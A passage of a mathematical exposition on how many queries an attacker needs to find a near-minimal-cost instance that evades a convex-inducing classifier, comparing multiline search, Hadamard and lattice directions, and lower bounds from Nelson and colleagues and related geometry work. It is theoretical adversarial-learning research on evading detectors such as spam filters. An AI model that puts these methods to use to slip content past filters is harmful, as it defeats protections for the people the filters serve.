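An attacker that uses only single-feature queries cannot avoid this loss, however it interprets the answers. Suppose one classifier flags an instance if every feature has changed by less than 10, and another flags it if the changes add up to less than 10. Both flag every single-feature change below 10 and accept every larger one, so the attacker gets the same answers from both. Under L∞ cost with 100 features, the first has a MAC of 10 and the second a MAC of 0.1, since changing every feature by 0.1 evades it. Under L2 cost, the MACs are 10 and 1. In either case the attacker returns an instance with a cost of about 10, which is close to the minimum for the first classifier but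 about 100 times the minimum for the second under L∞ cost and about 10 times under L2 cost.

### More directions

With only two features, the attacker can remove most of the loss by adding directions. Under L2 cost, the hull of M evenly spaced directions is a regular polygon with its corners at distance C⁺ from the target. Its boundary is closest to the target at the midpoints of its sides, which are at an angle of π/M from the nearest corner, so C† = C⁺ · cos(π/M) and the loss is a factor of 1/cos(π/M). The excess is 41 per cent with four directions, about 8 per cent with eight and about 2 per cent with sixteen. Doubling the number of directions cuts the excess to roughly a quarter.

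Eight is also the smallest number of directions that allows ε = 0.1, because seven lose 11 per cent. But with eight, the binary search has to reach an accuracy of about 0.016. For a starting ratio of 16, that takes eight steps instead of five, so plain search needs up to 64 queries. Ten directions lose only 5 per cent and need six steps, so they take at most 60 queries.

The number of directions grows quickly with the number of features. Naszódi, Nazarov and Ryabogin (2017) show in *Fine approximation of convex bodies by polytopes* that the hull of at most e^(O(D)) · ε^(−(D−1)/2) points can approximate any convex body in D dimensions from the inside to accuracy ε. This covers every Lp ball with p ≥ 1, and the attacker can use the points as search directions after rescaling them to unit cost. For D = 2 the count grows like 1/√ε, as it does for the polygon. Each further feature multiplies the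 count by another 1/√ε, which is 10 for ε = 0.01, and the first factor also grows, at most exponentially with D.

Their bound removes a logarithmic factor from an earlier one in Barvinok's *Thrifty approximations of convex bodies by polytopes* (2012). According to Barvinok, the dependence on ε cannot be improved for bodies with a smooth boundary, such as the L2 ball. The L∞ ball has flat sides, so its 2^D corners are enough for any accuracy. That is 8 directions for three features and 1,024 for ten, which an attacker could still manage, but more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

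### Better directions for L∞ cost

An attacker with many features can still reduce the loss under L∞ cost without adding a single direction. It needs a Hadamard matrix, which is a square matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular to one another. For four features, one such matrix has these rows:

- h₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)
- h₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)
- h₃ = (1, 1, −1, −1)
- h₄ = (1, −1, −1, 1)

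The rows and their negatives give 2D search directions, each of which changes every feature by the same amount and so has an L∞ cost of 1. With four features, these eight directions are half of the 16 corners of the L∞ ball. Each of the other eight corners is a combination of rows such as

(1, 1, 1, −1) = ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − ½h₄.

The absolute values of the coefficients sum to 2, so this corner is twice as far out as the hull's boundary in the same direction. The loss is therefore 2, compared with 4 for single-feature directions.

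For general D, one can write any change Δ as a sum of multiples a_i of the rows. Because the rows are perpendicular and each has a squared length of D, the squares of the coefficients add up to ‖Δ‖²/D, where ‖Δ‖ is the ordinary straight-line length of Δ. The sizes of D numbers add up to at most √D times the square root of the sum of their squares. Therefore

Σ |a_i| ≤ √D · ‖Δ‖/√D = ‖Δ‖.

If no feature changes by more than C, then ‖Δ‖ is at most C · √D. The change therefore lies in the hull of the signed rows when they are stretched to cost C · √D, so the loss is at most √D. With 100 features, the loss falls from 100 to 10 with the same number of directions, 200.

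The same √D limit holds for every p ≥ 2. When the Hadamard rows are scaled to an Lp cost of C⁺, their entries have size C⁺/D^(1/p), and a change with Lp cost C has a Euclidean length of at most C · D^(1/2 − 1/p). The powers that involve p cancel, leaving √D. At p = 2, the Hadamard directions do no better than single-feature directions because they are a rotated copy of them. For p between 1 and 2, single-feature directions are better. By choosing between the two sets, the attacker keeps the loss at or below √D for every p ≥ 1.

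Hadamard matrices with more than two rows exist only when the number of rows is a multiple of 4. They exist for 100 features but not for 99. An attacker with 99 features can delete a column from the matrix for 100, which gives 200 directions and a loss of at most 10 under L∞ cost.

### Covering blocks of features under L2 cost

Under L2 cost, the attacker can combine the polygon with the single-feature directions. It divides the 100 features into 50 pairs and searches in eight evenly spaced directions within each pair, for a total of 400 directions.

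A change of length 1 splits into 50 parts, one for each pair. The squares of the parts' lengths add up to 1, so the lengths add up to at most √50. The eight directions within each pair have a loss of 1.08, so the total loss is at most 1.08 · √50, or 7.65, instead of 10. In general, if each of s blocks has a loss of λ, the total loss is at most λ · √s. With four directions per pair, which can be the single-feature directions, this formula gives the expected 1.41 · √50 = 10.

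Larger blocks do better. Four features have an especially good set of 24 directions, consisting of the eight single-feature changes and the 16 changes that alter all four features by ½ up or down. These lose a factor of √2, no more than four directions do in the plane. Eight features have a set of 240 directions with the same loss, the shortest vectors of a regular arrangement of points known as the E8 lattice. With 100 features, the possibilities compare as follows:

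| Blocks | Number of directions | Loss under L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 200 | 10 |
| 50 pairs, 8 directions each | 400 | 7.65 |
| 25 blocks of four, 24 directions each | 600 | 7.07 |
| 12 blocks of eight, 240 directions each, and one of four | 2,904 | 5.10 |

The additional directions need not require many queries. With the random-order search and L = 10, 600 directions take at most about 670 queries on average, and 2,904 directions take about 2,990. After the search, the attacker can still guarantee only a cost of five to seven times the minimum, though the result may be much better against a particular classifier.

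In *Constructive approximation of a ball by polytopes*, Kochol (1994) works out this construction for any number of features. For each block of r features, he chooses directions so that every unit vector in the block is within a distance of 1 of at least one of them. The hull of these directions contains a ball of radius ½ around the origin. Otherwise a flat cut could separate the hull from a point within ½ of the origin, and the unit vector perpendicular to the cut, on the point's side, would be more than 1 away from every chosen direction. The loss per block is therefore at most 2.

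Kochol's directions are all the points with whole-number coordinates inside a ball of radius 3√r, scaled to length 1. There are at most b^r of them for some constant b. If r is about log D / log b, each block has at most D directions and the whole set has fewer than D². With D/r blocks, the loss is at most 2 · √(D/r), which is on the order of √(D/log D).

This theorem does not help yet at 100 features. Kochol's proof gives a constant b of about 14.5, and his construction uses blocks of more than one feature only when the number of directions exceeds b² · D, or about 21,000. With D² = 10,000 directions, it uses only single-feature blocks. Small blocks chosen by hand, as in the table, do better at this size.

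Using fewer directions, on the other hand, is not worth the increase in loss. The attacker needs at least D + 1 directions to surround the target. If they point to the corners of a regular simplex, the D-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle, the loss under L2 cost is D. With 100 features, cutting the number of directions from 200 to 101 raises the loss from 10 to 100. Kochol also gives sets of intermediate size, including one with 191 directions and a loss of 13.8.

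### How far better directions can go

Kochol's construction is the best possible under L2 cost up to a constant factor. Kochol cites a bound from Bárány and Füredi's *Approximation of the sphere by polytopes having few vertices* (1988), which shows that the hull of M points on the unit sphere has a small volume. A ball inside the hull cannot have a larger volume than the hull, so its radius is at most on the order of √(log(M/D)/D), and the loss is at least on the order of √(D/log(M/D)). For D^k points, Barvinok gives this limit as √(D/(k · log D)) up to a constant factor, which still grows with D when k is fixed. Multiline search therefore cannot reach a fixed accuracy under L2 cost with polynomially many directions, and Nelson and colleagues prove that no other algorithm can do so with polynomially many queries.

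Barvinok's upper bounds also cover costs outside the Lp family, because they hold for every convex cost ball that is symmetric about the target. This includes the cost balls of attackers who care about particular combinations of features. For any such cost, some set of at most 8D directions has a loss of at most 3√D. An attacker can find it by taking the smallest ellipsoid that is centred on the target and contains the cost ball, then selecting at most 4D of the points where the two touch, together with their opposites. With 100 features, this guarantees a loss of at most 30 from 800 directions. That is worse than the loss of 10 from 200 directions available under any Lp cost with p ≥ 1, but the attacker only needs to know that the cost ball is convex and symmetric to be sure that such a set exists.

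A larger set of directions improves this guarantee slowly. Under L2 cost, the 40 single-feature directions in 20 dimensions achieve a loss of 4.47. In Barvinok's example of a symmetric convex body in 20 dimensions, 12,480 points are enough for a loss of 3.18.

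## Why can no algorithm search efficiently under L2 and higher Lp costs?

Nelson and colleagues prove that if the flagged region may be any convex set, an attacker working with 100 features needs more than 10³⁷ queries to be sure of an L2 cost within 10 per cent of the MAC. This bound holds even if the attacker queries points off the directions used in multiline search, or uses earlier answers to choose each new query.

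### A ball with one slice missing

As in the proof of the max{D, L} bound, the classifier f flags every point that costs less than C⁻. Under L2 cost, these points form a round ball. The second classifier, g, flags the same ball but accepts the slice beyond a flat cut perpendicular to some direction u. The distance from the target to the cut is slightly less than C⁻/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.1, the cut is about 91 per cent of the way from the target to the ball's surface.

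Both flagged regions are convex, since cutting a convex set along a hyperplane leaves a convex set. The MAC of f is C⁻, and the MAC of g is the distance to the cut, which is smaller by a factor of more than 1 + ε. The two classifiers therefore have no ε-IMAC in common.

The two classifiers give different answers only inside the slice. An attacker that faces f and has not yet queried a point in the slice cannot tell whether it faces g instead. Since the slice could be in any direction, an attacker that must always succeed has to place a query in every possible slice. (This assumes that C⁻/(1 + ε) is greater than the known lower bound C⁺. Otherwise x⁻ is already good enough.)

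Adapting to the answers does not help. The classifier f flags every query inside the ball and accepts every other query, so its answers tell the attacker nothing that could guide the next query. Under f, the attacker's starting instance x⁻ is already optimal because its cost is C⁻, and the attacker needs the queries only to be sure of this. But if it stops early and the classifier is g, x⁻ has a higher cost than necessary.

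The same construction doesn't prevent efficient search under L1 cost. Every such slice contains at least one of the ball's 2D corners, by the vertex lemma, so the attacker can test all the slices with 2D queries just inside the corners. By contrast, the slices of an L2 ball can be almost anywhere on the surface without overlapping.

### Covering the sphere

A query in a slice stays there when the attacker moves it straight outwards from the target. The attacker therefore loses nothing by placing all its queries just under the surface of the ball, where the slice forms a round cap centred on the direction u. The cap's half-angle φ, measured from u to the rim, satisfies cos φ = 1/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.1, φ is 24.6 degrees.

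A query lies in the slice if its direction is within φ of u. Every direction u must have such a query, so the caps of half-angle φ around the queries must cover the whole sphere. With two features, the sphere is a circle and each cap is an arc of 49.2 degrees. Covering the circle takes eight arcs, which is also how many search directions multiline search needs for this accuracy.

With more features, one can compare areas. The slice fits inside a half-ball that stands on the same flat base, whose radius is C⁻ · sin φ. Because both bodies are convex and the slice is the inner one, its curved surface is smaller than that of the half-ball. The half-ball's curved surface is ½ · (sin φ)^(D−1) times the area of the full sphere, so no cap covers more than this share. The attacker therefore needs at least 2/(sin φ)^(D−1) queries. Since sin²φ = 1 − 1/(1 + ε)², this is

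2 · ( (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((D−1)/2).

Theorem 13 in the longer 2010 paper gives a slightly smaller number:

( (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((D−2)/2).

Nelson and colleagues obtain it from a covering result that Wyner published in 1965. Their second classifier flags the convex hull of the flagged queries instead of a sliced ball, but it leads to the same covering. (The printed proof begins by supposing that the attacker makes fewer than D + 1 queries. This seems to be left over from the proof of the max{D, L} bound, and the argument does not use it.)

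For ε = 0.1, the fraction in the formula is 1.21/0.21, or 5.76, so every two extra features multiply the number of queries by almost six. Theorem 13 requires about 1,100 queries for 10 features, 7 million for 20 and 2 × 10³⁷ for 100. A more tolerant attacker fares better. For 100 features, the minimum numbers of queries are:

| Cost guaranteed, as a multiple of the MAC | Theorem 13 | From the exact area of a cap |
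|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 × 10³⁷ | 10³⁹ |
| 1.5 | 3 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹³ |
| 2 | 1.3 million | 20 million |
| 3 | 321 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 24 | about 170 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 |

The last row is consistent with multiline search, which guarantees a factor of 10 with 100 features by using 200 single-feature directions. Nelson and colleagues make the same check for general D. When the factor is √D, their formula never exceeds √e, or about 1.65, so it does not rule out an efficient search.

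For a fixed number of features and a small ε, the bound grows like (1/ε)^((D−1)/2), as does the number of directions that Naszódi and colleagues found to be enough. The two match because the caps around a set of directions cover the sphere exactly when the hull of those directions contains a ball of size 1/(1 + ε), which means their loss is at most 1 + ε. Under L2 cost, a good set of search directions is therefore also close to the shortest list of queries that could work.

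Even with two features, no algorithm can search efficiently in the strict sense, because the number of arcs needed to cover the circle grows like 1/√ε. This is roughly 2^(L/2), which is not polynomial in L. In practice, this hardly matters with two features, because 23 arcs are enough for ε = 0.01.

### One slice for each pattern of signs

Lp balls other than the L2 ball are not round, so the area of a cap depends on its position. Theorem 12 covers every p above 1 and avoids this difficulty by using only 2^D slices, one for each pattern of D plus and minus signs. For example, the pattern (+, +, −) stands for raising the first two features and lowering the third. The proof below uses equal weights, which the attacker can always arrange by changing the features' units.

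For each pattern, a point x's total is the sum of the sizes of the feature changes whose signs match the pattern, minus the sizes of the rest. The pattern's slice contains the points whose total is at least t. The lowest-cost way to reach a total of t is to change every feature by t/D, with signs matching the pattern, which costs t/D^((p−1)/p). If t is slightly below C⁻ · D^((p−1)/p)/(1 + ε), the sliced ball has a MAC slightly below C⁻/(1 + ε), as before. For L∞ cost, the exponent (p − 1)/p is 1.

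Now take a query inside the ball whose signs agree with the pattern in m features. The other features can only lower the total. The m agreeing features add at most C⁻ · m^((p−1)/p), because the query costs less than C⁻ and an even split again gets the most out of that cost. To land in the slice, the query must therefore agree with the pattern in at least a share

(1 + ε)^(−p/(p−1))

of the features. For ε = 0.1 this is 83 per cent under L2 cost and 91 per cent under L∞ cost.

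With 100 features under L∞ cost, a query can therefore differ from the pattern in at most nine signs. About 2 × 10¹² of the more than 10³⁰ patterns lie within nine signs of any given one, so the attacker needs at least 6 × 10¹⁷ queries to reach every slice.

The general bound comes from the same count. Let δ be the share of features in which the query may differ from the pattern, so δ = 1 − (1 + ε)^(−p/(p−1)). If δ is below ½, at most 2^(D·H(δ)) patterns lie within δD signs of a given one, where

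H(δ) = −δ · log₂ δ − (1 − δ) · log₂(1 − δ)

is the entropy of δ. The attacker therefore needs at least 2^(D·(1−H(δ))) queries. Since H(δ) is less than 1 when δ is below ½, this number grows exponentially with D.

The condition on δ limits the theorem to ε < 2^((p−1)/p) − 1, or ε < 1 for L∞ cost. This limit is about 0.41 for L2 cost and 0.07 for p = 1.1. As with Theorem 13, ε must also be below C⁻/C⁺ − 1, a condition missing from the printed statement. The theorem can be weak even within this range. For L2 cost with 100 features and ε = 0.1, it gives a lower bound of about 10¹⁰ queries, far fewer than Theorem 13 gives.

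Nelson and colleagues say it is generally unclear whether efficient algorithms can achieve accuracies between this limit and that of single-feature directions. They close the gap only for L2 cost, with Theorem 13. Under L∞ cost with 100 features, Theorem 12 leaves open every factor between 2 and 100, and the Hadamard directions narrow that range only to 2 through 10.

### Counting the wrong signs too

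Theorem 12 extends only to a factor of 2 under L∞ cost because its proof leaves out the changes that have the wrong sign. Any query agrees with a typical pattern in about half of the features, and the other half subtracts about as much from the total as the first half adds. Without that subtraction, the query could reach half of the largest possible total, which is where the slice begins when ε = 1.

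To count both halves, choose the pattern at random by tossing a fair coin for each feature. For any fixed query, the total is then a sum of D changes with random signs, most of which cancel out. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the probability that the total reaches t is at most

exp( −t² / (2ℓ²) ),

where ℓ is the straight-line length of the query's change. For p ≥ 2, a query that costs less than C⁻ has a length below C⁻ · D^(1/2 − 1/p). Substituting this and the value of t gives

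t²/ℓ² ≥ D^(2 − 2/p) / (D^(1 − 2/p) · (1 + ε)²) = D/(1 + ε)²,

so the query lands in the slice with probability at most exp(−D/(2(1 + ε)²)). For p between 1 and 2, the length is below C⁻ itself, and the probability is at most exp(−D^(2 − 2/p)/(2(1 + ε)²)).

If the attacker makes fewer queries than 1 divided by this probability, the expected number of its queries in a random slice is below 1. At least one slice then contains none of them, so the attacker cannot stop. For p ≥ 2, it therefore needs at least exp(D/(2(1 + ε)²)) queries.

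This covers the accuracies that Theorem 12 leaves open. To guarantee at most twice the minimum L∞ cost, an attacker needs at least 268,000 queries with 100 features and about 2 × 10⁵⁴ with 1,000. For any p above 1, polynomially many queries cannot guarantee a cost within a fixed factor of the minimum, because D and D^(2 − 2/p) both eventually exceed every constant multiple of log D.

For p below 2, the Hoeffding bound can stay small until there are very many features. With p = 1.5 and ε = 0.1, it is only about 7,350 queries for 100 features, although it rises to 9 × 10¹⁷ for 1,000. With p = 1.1, the exponent grows like D^0.18, and at ε = 0.1 the bound does not exceed D until there are more than a billion features. For costs this close to L1, Theorem 12 gives a much stronger lower bound when ε is small. At p = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, that bound is about 4 × 10¹⁵ queries for 100 features. At p =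 1, the Hoeffding bound no longer grows with D, as expected, since multiline search handles L1 costs efficiently.

### Random queries

The random slices also rule out an attacker that chooses its queries at random and accepts a small chance of failure. If this attacker runs twice with the same coin tosses, once against f and once against a ball with a random slice missing, the two runs are identical until a query lands in the slice. To succeed against the sliced ball, the attacker must return an accepted instance with cost below C⁻, and all such instances are in the slice.

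So the attacker can succeed against the sliced ball only if one of its Q queries in the run against f, or the instance it returns there, lies in the slice. If each of these points has at most a probability q of being in the slice, the attacker succeeds with probability at most (Q + 1) · q. By this bound, it needs about 2/(3q) queries to succeed two thirds of the time, compared with about 1/q to succeed every time.

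In a remark in *Deterministic and Randomized Polynomial-Time Approximation of Radii*, Brieden, Gritzmann and colleagues (2001) make essentially this argument for convex bodies in general. If a body is a ball with a piece missing, and the piece takes up 1/M of the ball's volume, an algorithm needs at least M/3 queries to tell a copy of the body from the full ball with probability two thirds. They also note that 3M random points are enough. However, queries just under the surface land in a slice more often than random points of the ball do, so an exact count should use the slice's share of the surface instead of its share of the volume.

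Randomness does help with the related problem of estimating a convex body's volume, which randomised algorithms can do to any accuracy with polynomially many queries. Bárány and Füredi (1987) showed in *Computing the Volume is Difficult* that, for every deterministic polynomial-time method, there are bodies for which the upper and lower bounds on the volume differ by a factor of at least (cD/log D)^D, where c is a constant. Missing a slice that few queries can find barely affects a volume estimate, but it can matter for the MAC. In 100 dimensions, removing the slice for ε = 0.1 takes away less than one part in 10³⁹ of the ball's volume, yet it lowers the MAC by 9 per cent.

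Randomness can improve the factor for a given number of queries. For L2 cost, Brieden and colleagues' method for estimating the diameter of a body translates into a simple attack that searches in random directions. The flat surface that touches the largest flagged ball around the target at the lowest-cost exit point has the entire flagged region on the target's side. A ray from the target at an angle θ to the direction of that point therefore leaves the flagged region at a cost of at most MAC/cos θ.

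With 100 features, about one random direction in 171 is within 75.5 degrees of the lowest-cost direction out of the region. Searching along one of these finds an instance that costs at most about four times the MAC, because 1/cos 75.5° is 4. An attacker who draws 342 random directions has an 86 per cent chance of including at least one, and a random-order search with L = 10 then takes about 406 queries on average. The best of the fixed sets in the previous section needs 2,904 directions for a factor of 5.1. However, the fixed set guarantees its factor in every run, whereas the random set misses 14 per cent of the time and the attacker cannot tell when it has.

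### The best factor within reach

The Hoeffding bound also shows how the best possible factor grows with the number of features. For p ≥ 2, setting exp(D/(2(1 + ε)²)) equal to Dᵏ and solving for the factor gives

1 + ε = √( D / (2k · ln D) ).

An attacker with fewer than Dᵏ queries cannot guarantee a smaller factor than this. With 100 features and 10,000 queries, the limit is 2.3. With 10,000 features, it rises to 16.5, even with 100 million queries.

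Bárány and Füredi found this threshold for L2 cost in 1987, long before the theory of evasion, while studying the width of a convex body, which is the smallest distance between two parallel flat surfaces that enclose it. If a flagged region is symmetric about the target instance, its width is twice the MAC. Elekes (1986), in *A geometric inequality and the complexity of computing volume*, had already derived limits on computing volume and width. Bárány and Füredi report that he ruled out a factor of 2 for the width.

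Bárány and Füredi raised this to √(D/(c · log D)) by running any algorithm on the unit ball and collecting the points it queries. They moved these points out to the surface, added their opposites and the single-feature corners, and took the convex hull. The algorithm gets the same answers for this hull as for the ball. But with about Dᵏ points, some cap of the ball always contains none of them and has its flat base only √(2k · log D/D) from the centre, so the hull is far narrower than the ball.

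When their algorithm queries a point outside the body, it learns the label and a flat surface that separates the point from the body. The limit holds even with this extra information, so it also holds for an attacker that learns only "flagged" or "accepted". The 2010 paper by Nelson and colleagues does not cite this work, which already implies that polynomially many queries cannot achieve any fixed accuracy under L2 cost. The paper's Theorem 13 adds an explicit number of queries for each D and ε.

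Brieden and colleagues extended these limits to every Lp distance and constructed sets of directions to match them. One of the quantities they study is the inradius, the size of the largest ball that fits inside a body. For a flagged region that is symmetric about the target, the inradius is the MAC. Since their hardest cases are symmetric and their algorithms receive more informative answers than an attacker does, the limits carry over to evasion. Up to constant factors, they are:

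| Cost | Best factor achieved with polynomially many directions | Factor that polynomially many queries cannot beat |
|---|---|---|
| p between 1 and 2 | (D/log D)^(1 − 1/p) | (D/log D)^(1 − 1/p) |
| p above 2 | √D/(log D)^(1/p) | √(D/log D) |
| L∞ | √D | √(D/log D) |

For p up to 2, the two columns agree, so better directions could improve on the known ones by at most a constant factor. Their directions extend Kochol's block construction to these costs. For p above 2, they combine such blocks with Hadamard matrices, and they conjecture that this result can be improved. The remaining gap is small. Under L∞ cost, it is on the order of √(log D), or about 2.1 for 100 features and 3.7 for a million.

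The random sign patterns give the same limit as the table for p ≥ 2, and they also cover attackers that choose queries at random. For p between 1 and 2, they give a limit on the order of D^(1 − 1/p)/√(log D), which is lower than the table's by a power of log D. Brieden and colleagues get the higher limit for deterministic algorithms by comparing volumes, as Bárány and Füredi did for L2 cost.

### If the attacker could read the rules

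An attacker who could read the classifier's rules would see the missing slice immediately. More generally, if a list of linear inequalities defines the flagged region, the shortest way out goes through one of its flat sides. The attacker can compute the distance to each side with a short formula and take the smallest.

However, the difficulty can depend greatly on how the rules describe the region. A flagged region could instead be the convex hull of a list of known malicious instances, and the list might be short even if the hull has an enormous number of flat sides. Brieden and colleagues report that computing the L2 inradius is NP-hard for symmetric bodies described this way, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Under L2 cost, even an attacker with the full list may therefore be unable to compute the MAC exactly.

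Given a list of n points, a polynomial-time algorithm can still approximate their width to within a factor on the order of √(log n), according to *Approximating the Radii of Point Sets*. If the points are symmetric about the target, this also approximates the MAC. When the number of points is polynomial in D, the factor grows like √(log D), much more slowly than the √(D/log D) factor that limits an attacker who can only submit queries.

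Another way to see the difficulty is to convert the search for the nearest surface into a search for the farthest point. Suppose the flagged region is symmetric about the target instance. For every flat surface that bounds the region on one side, we can replace the surface, at distance s from the target, with a point at distance 1/s in the same direction. These points, together with everything between them and the target, form a new convex body called the polar. The nearest surface becomes the farthest point, so finding the MAC amounts to finding the point of the polar farthest from the target, a task known as norm maximisation.

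Norm maximisation has no counterpart to the cuts that guide the attacker when the accepted region is convex, because a convex body can have many far corners in unrelated directions. Brieden and colleagues' proof for randomised algorithms uses a ball with two long spikes on opposite sides, the polar counterpart of a pair of slices. An algorithm that misses the spikes cannot distinguish the body from a plain ball.

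Maximising a norm is hard even over some very simple bodies that are completely known. Brieden and colleagues cite a proof that maximising the L2 norm is NP-hard for a parallelotope, the D-dimensional counterpart of a parallelogram. Only 2D inequalities are needed to describe a parallelotope, but any of its 2^D corners could be the farthest point.

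## Does near-optimal evasion require learning the classifier's boundary?

Nelson and colleagues claim that near-optimal evasion does not require learning the classifier's boundary, and under L1 cost it can take far fewer queries. With 100 features and L = 10, an attacker facing a convex flagged region needs at most about 259 queries on average to find an ε-IMAC, while a deterministic algorithm that tries to learn the region to within 10 per cent of its volume can need 10³⁰. This advantage largely disappears under L2 cost.

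### What the attacker must know before it stops

At any point in a search, some classifiers in the family are consistent with all the answers so far. This set is the version space. The attacker may stop as soon as at least one instance is an ε-IMAC for every classifier f in the version space:

⋂ ε-IMAC(f, A) ≠ ∅

The classifiers may disagree about almost everything else. The lower-bound proofs in the earlier sections used two consistent classifiers with no ε-IMAC in common to show that this condition fails.

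When the flagged region is convex, the attacker can stop once it has an instance that is accepted by every classifier consistent with its queries so far and whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the radius of the largest cost ball inside the convex hull of the known flagged points.

The attacker doesn't need to have queried that instance. Suppose the target is (0, 0), and the classifier flags (1, 8) but accepts (2, 5). The flagged region is convex, so if (1, 8) and (3, 2) were both flagged, their midpoint (2, 5) would be flagged too. The classifier must therefore accept (3, 2). With equal weights, the L1 cost of (3, 2) is 5, while that of (2, 5) is 7.

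Active learning algorithms, which choose the examples to be labelled, also use queries to shrink the version space. Nelson and colleagues describe the aim of active learning as minimising the expected number of disagreements among the remaining classifiers. That requires the classifiers to agree on nearly all inputs, while an attacker needs them to agree only on one accepted instance and on a lower bound for the MAC.

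### Two regions that an L1 search cannot tell apart

The two classifiers for 100 features described earlier give the same answer to every single-feature query. One flags an L1 ball of radius 10, and the other flags the box in which every feature changes by less than 10. The box has 100 factorial, or about 10¹⁵⁸, times the volume of the ball.

An attacker using multiline search finishes without knowing which of the two classifiers it faces. Under L1 cost it doesn't need to know, because both have a minimal adversarial cost (MAC) of 10 and the same single-feature change is near-optimal for both.

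The earlier two-dimensional run also left most of the boundary unexplored. After its 8 queries, the flagged region could have been a quadrilateral with an area of about 27, or the whole half-plane where x₁ is below 3. In either case, the instance (3.08, 0) is within 10 per cent of the minimum.

### What Lowd and Meek's attacker gets for its queries

Lowd and Meek's attacker recovers the weight that a linear classifier puts on every feature, then computes the best instance. Multiline search finds only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost. For every other feature, it sets an upper bound on that ratio, which usually takes one query in each direction in the random-order search.

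The recovered boundary is more useful than an ε-IMAC, though, because an attacker can use it to compute the best version of any other message, under any cost function, without further queries. An ε-IMAC is useful for only one target instance and one cost function. If Lowd and Meek's method takes about L · D = 1,000 queries, a spammer with fifty different messages would do better to recover the boundary once than to run fifty searches of up to 259 queries each. The spammer can do this because a linear classifier has only D weights and a threshold to find.

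### Learning an arbitrary convex region

A general convex region has no short description. Suppose a learner makes Q membership queries and gets answers consistent with a round ball. The flagged region could be the whole ball or only the tiny convex hull of the flagged queries.

We can bound the hull's share of the large ball's volume by using a smaller ball for each flagged query p, with the segment from the centre to p as its diameter. These smaller balls cover the hull. If a point x of the hull were outside all of them, then, with the centre as the origin, x · p would be less than x · x for every flagged query p. But x is a weighted average of those queries, so averaging the products with the same weights would give x · x < x · x, which is impossible. Each smaller ball has at most half the radius of the large one and therefore at most 1/2^D of its volume, so the hull fills at most a share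 Q/2^D of the large ball.

A deterministic learner has to give the same output whether the true region is the ball or the hull. If that output must be within 10 per cent of the true region, the ball and the hull can differ by at most 20 per cent. The learner then needs at least 0.8 · 2^D queries, or about 10³⁰ for 100 features. Elekes used this covering argument to show that volume is hard to compute.

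Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, prove that polynomially many queries are not enough to learn a convex region, although randomised algorithms can estimate its volume with that many. Their learner can request uniformly random points from the region as well as make membership queries, and must output a set within relative volume error ε of the region with probability above one half. For ε between 8/D and 1/8, this takes at least 2^(c·√(D/ε)) queries for some constant c.

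The hard examples are L1 balls with a low pyramid, or peak, added to some of their faces. An L1 ball in n dimensions has 2ⁿ flat faces, and the body stays convex whichever faces get a peak. This gives 2^(2ⁿ) different bodies, and a membership query can reveal at most one peak.

The peaks together make up only 1/(n − 1) of the ball's volume, so a learner could ignore them and still be nearly right. To prevent this, Goyal and Rademacher first use an error-correcting code to select bodies that differ in at least a quarter of their possible peaks. They then combine k such bodies, each with its own n features, into one body with D = kn features. The small differences accumulate across the blocks until any two of the combined bodies differ substantially. Because n and k both have to grow, n can grow only like √D, so the bound has a square root in the exponent.

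Although the abstract mentions only random samples, the theorem counts samples and membership queries together, so it does apply to an attacker's queries. However, it is weaker than Nelson and colleagues suggest when they cite it for a query count exponential in the dimension. Working out the constants in the proof for an error of 10 per cent gives about 190 queries for 1,024 features and 6 million for 4,096. For 100 features the bound is trivial. (The printed proof has a factor of 4 where it should have ¼, which affects only the constants.)

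The theorem also doesn't make evasion hard. When the target instance is at the centre of one of these bodies and the cost is L1 with equal weights, every body in the family has the same MAC, because each peak rises over the middle of a face and leaves the corners unchanged. A point just beyond any corner is an ε-IMAC for all of them, so the family used to prove that learning is hard is among the easiest to evade.

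Some convex regions are easier to learn. Goyal and Rademacher report that polynomially many random points are enough to approximately determine a body with polynomially many flat faces, though it was an open problem whether an algorithm could reconstruct the body in polynomial time. A filter that combines a few dozen linear rules would have such a region.

For the general case, *Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* (2019) limits how much a learner can improve on random guessing, a much more modest goal than learning the boundary. If the convex set is symmetric about the origin and inputs are drawn from a normal distribution, no algorithm with polynomially many membership queries can beat random guessing by more than the order of (log D)^(3/2)/√D, which approaches zero as D grows.

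### Where the advantage runs out

Under L2 cost, the attacker may have to check the region on all sides before it can stop. Even then, it knows only a minimum distance to the boundary in each direction, and the region may extend much further in most of them. But although the attacker doesn't need to learn the full boundary, the search can still be impractical: with 100 features and ε = 0.1, it can take more than 10³⁷ queries.

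When the number of features D is large, learning can even be easier than near-optimal L2 evasion, which takes a number of queries exponential in D. Goyal and Rademacher cite an algorithm by Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio that learns convex sets from labelled, normally distributed points in time 2^√D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. An attacker can generate such points and query their labels.

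The order reverses because a learner may get a thin slice of the region wrong and still have almost no error. If a learned copy missed a slice like the one in the L2 proof, an attacker who relied on that copy would overestimate the MAC. Nelson and colleagues say that efficient reverse engineering is sufficient for minimising cost over the estimated accepted region. Minimising cost over the true region requires an estimate that is accurate near the lowest-cost exit, which a small average error does not guarantee.

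If the accepted region is the convex one, the claim holds for every convex cost, including L2. The attacker doesn't need to map the boundary of the parts it cuts away. Learning the region would be as hard as before, because swapping the two labels does not change the learning problem.

### Can an attacker learn whatever a defender can?

Nelson and colleagues' result has also been cited as showing the opposite. In the introduction to *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) write that it shows how to reverse engineer arbitrary convex-inducing classifiers efficiently, at least approximately. Nelson and colleagues explicitly deny this. A page later, Vorobeychik and Li more accurately note that not all of these classifiers can be efficiently reverse engineered.

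Their own theorem covers a different situation, in which a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from some class. An attacker can then efficiently reverse engineer it by collecting ordinary inputs, getting the defender's classifier to label them and running the same learning algorithm on the labeled inputs. Since the class contains a classifier that fits these labels perfectly, the attacker can make its error as small as it likes.

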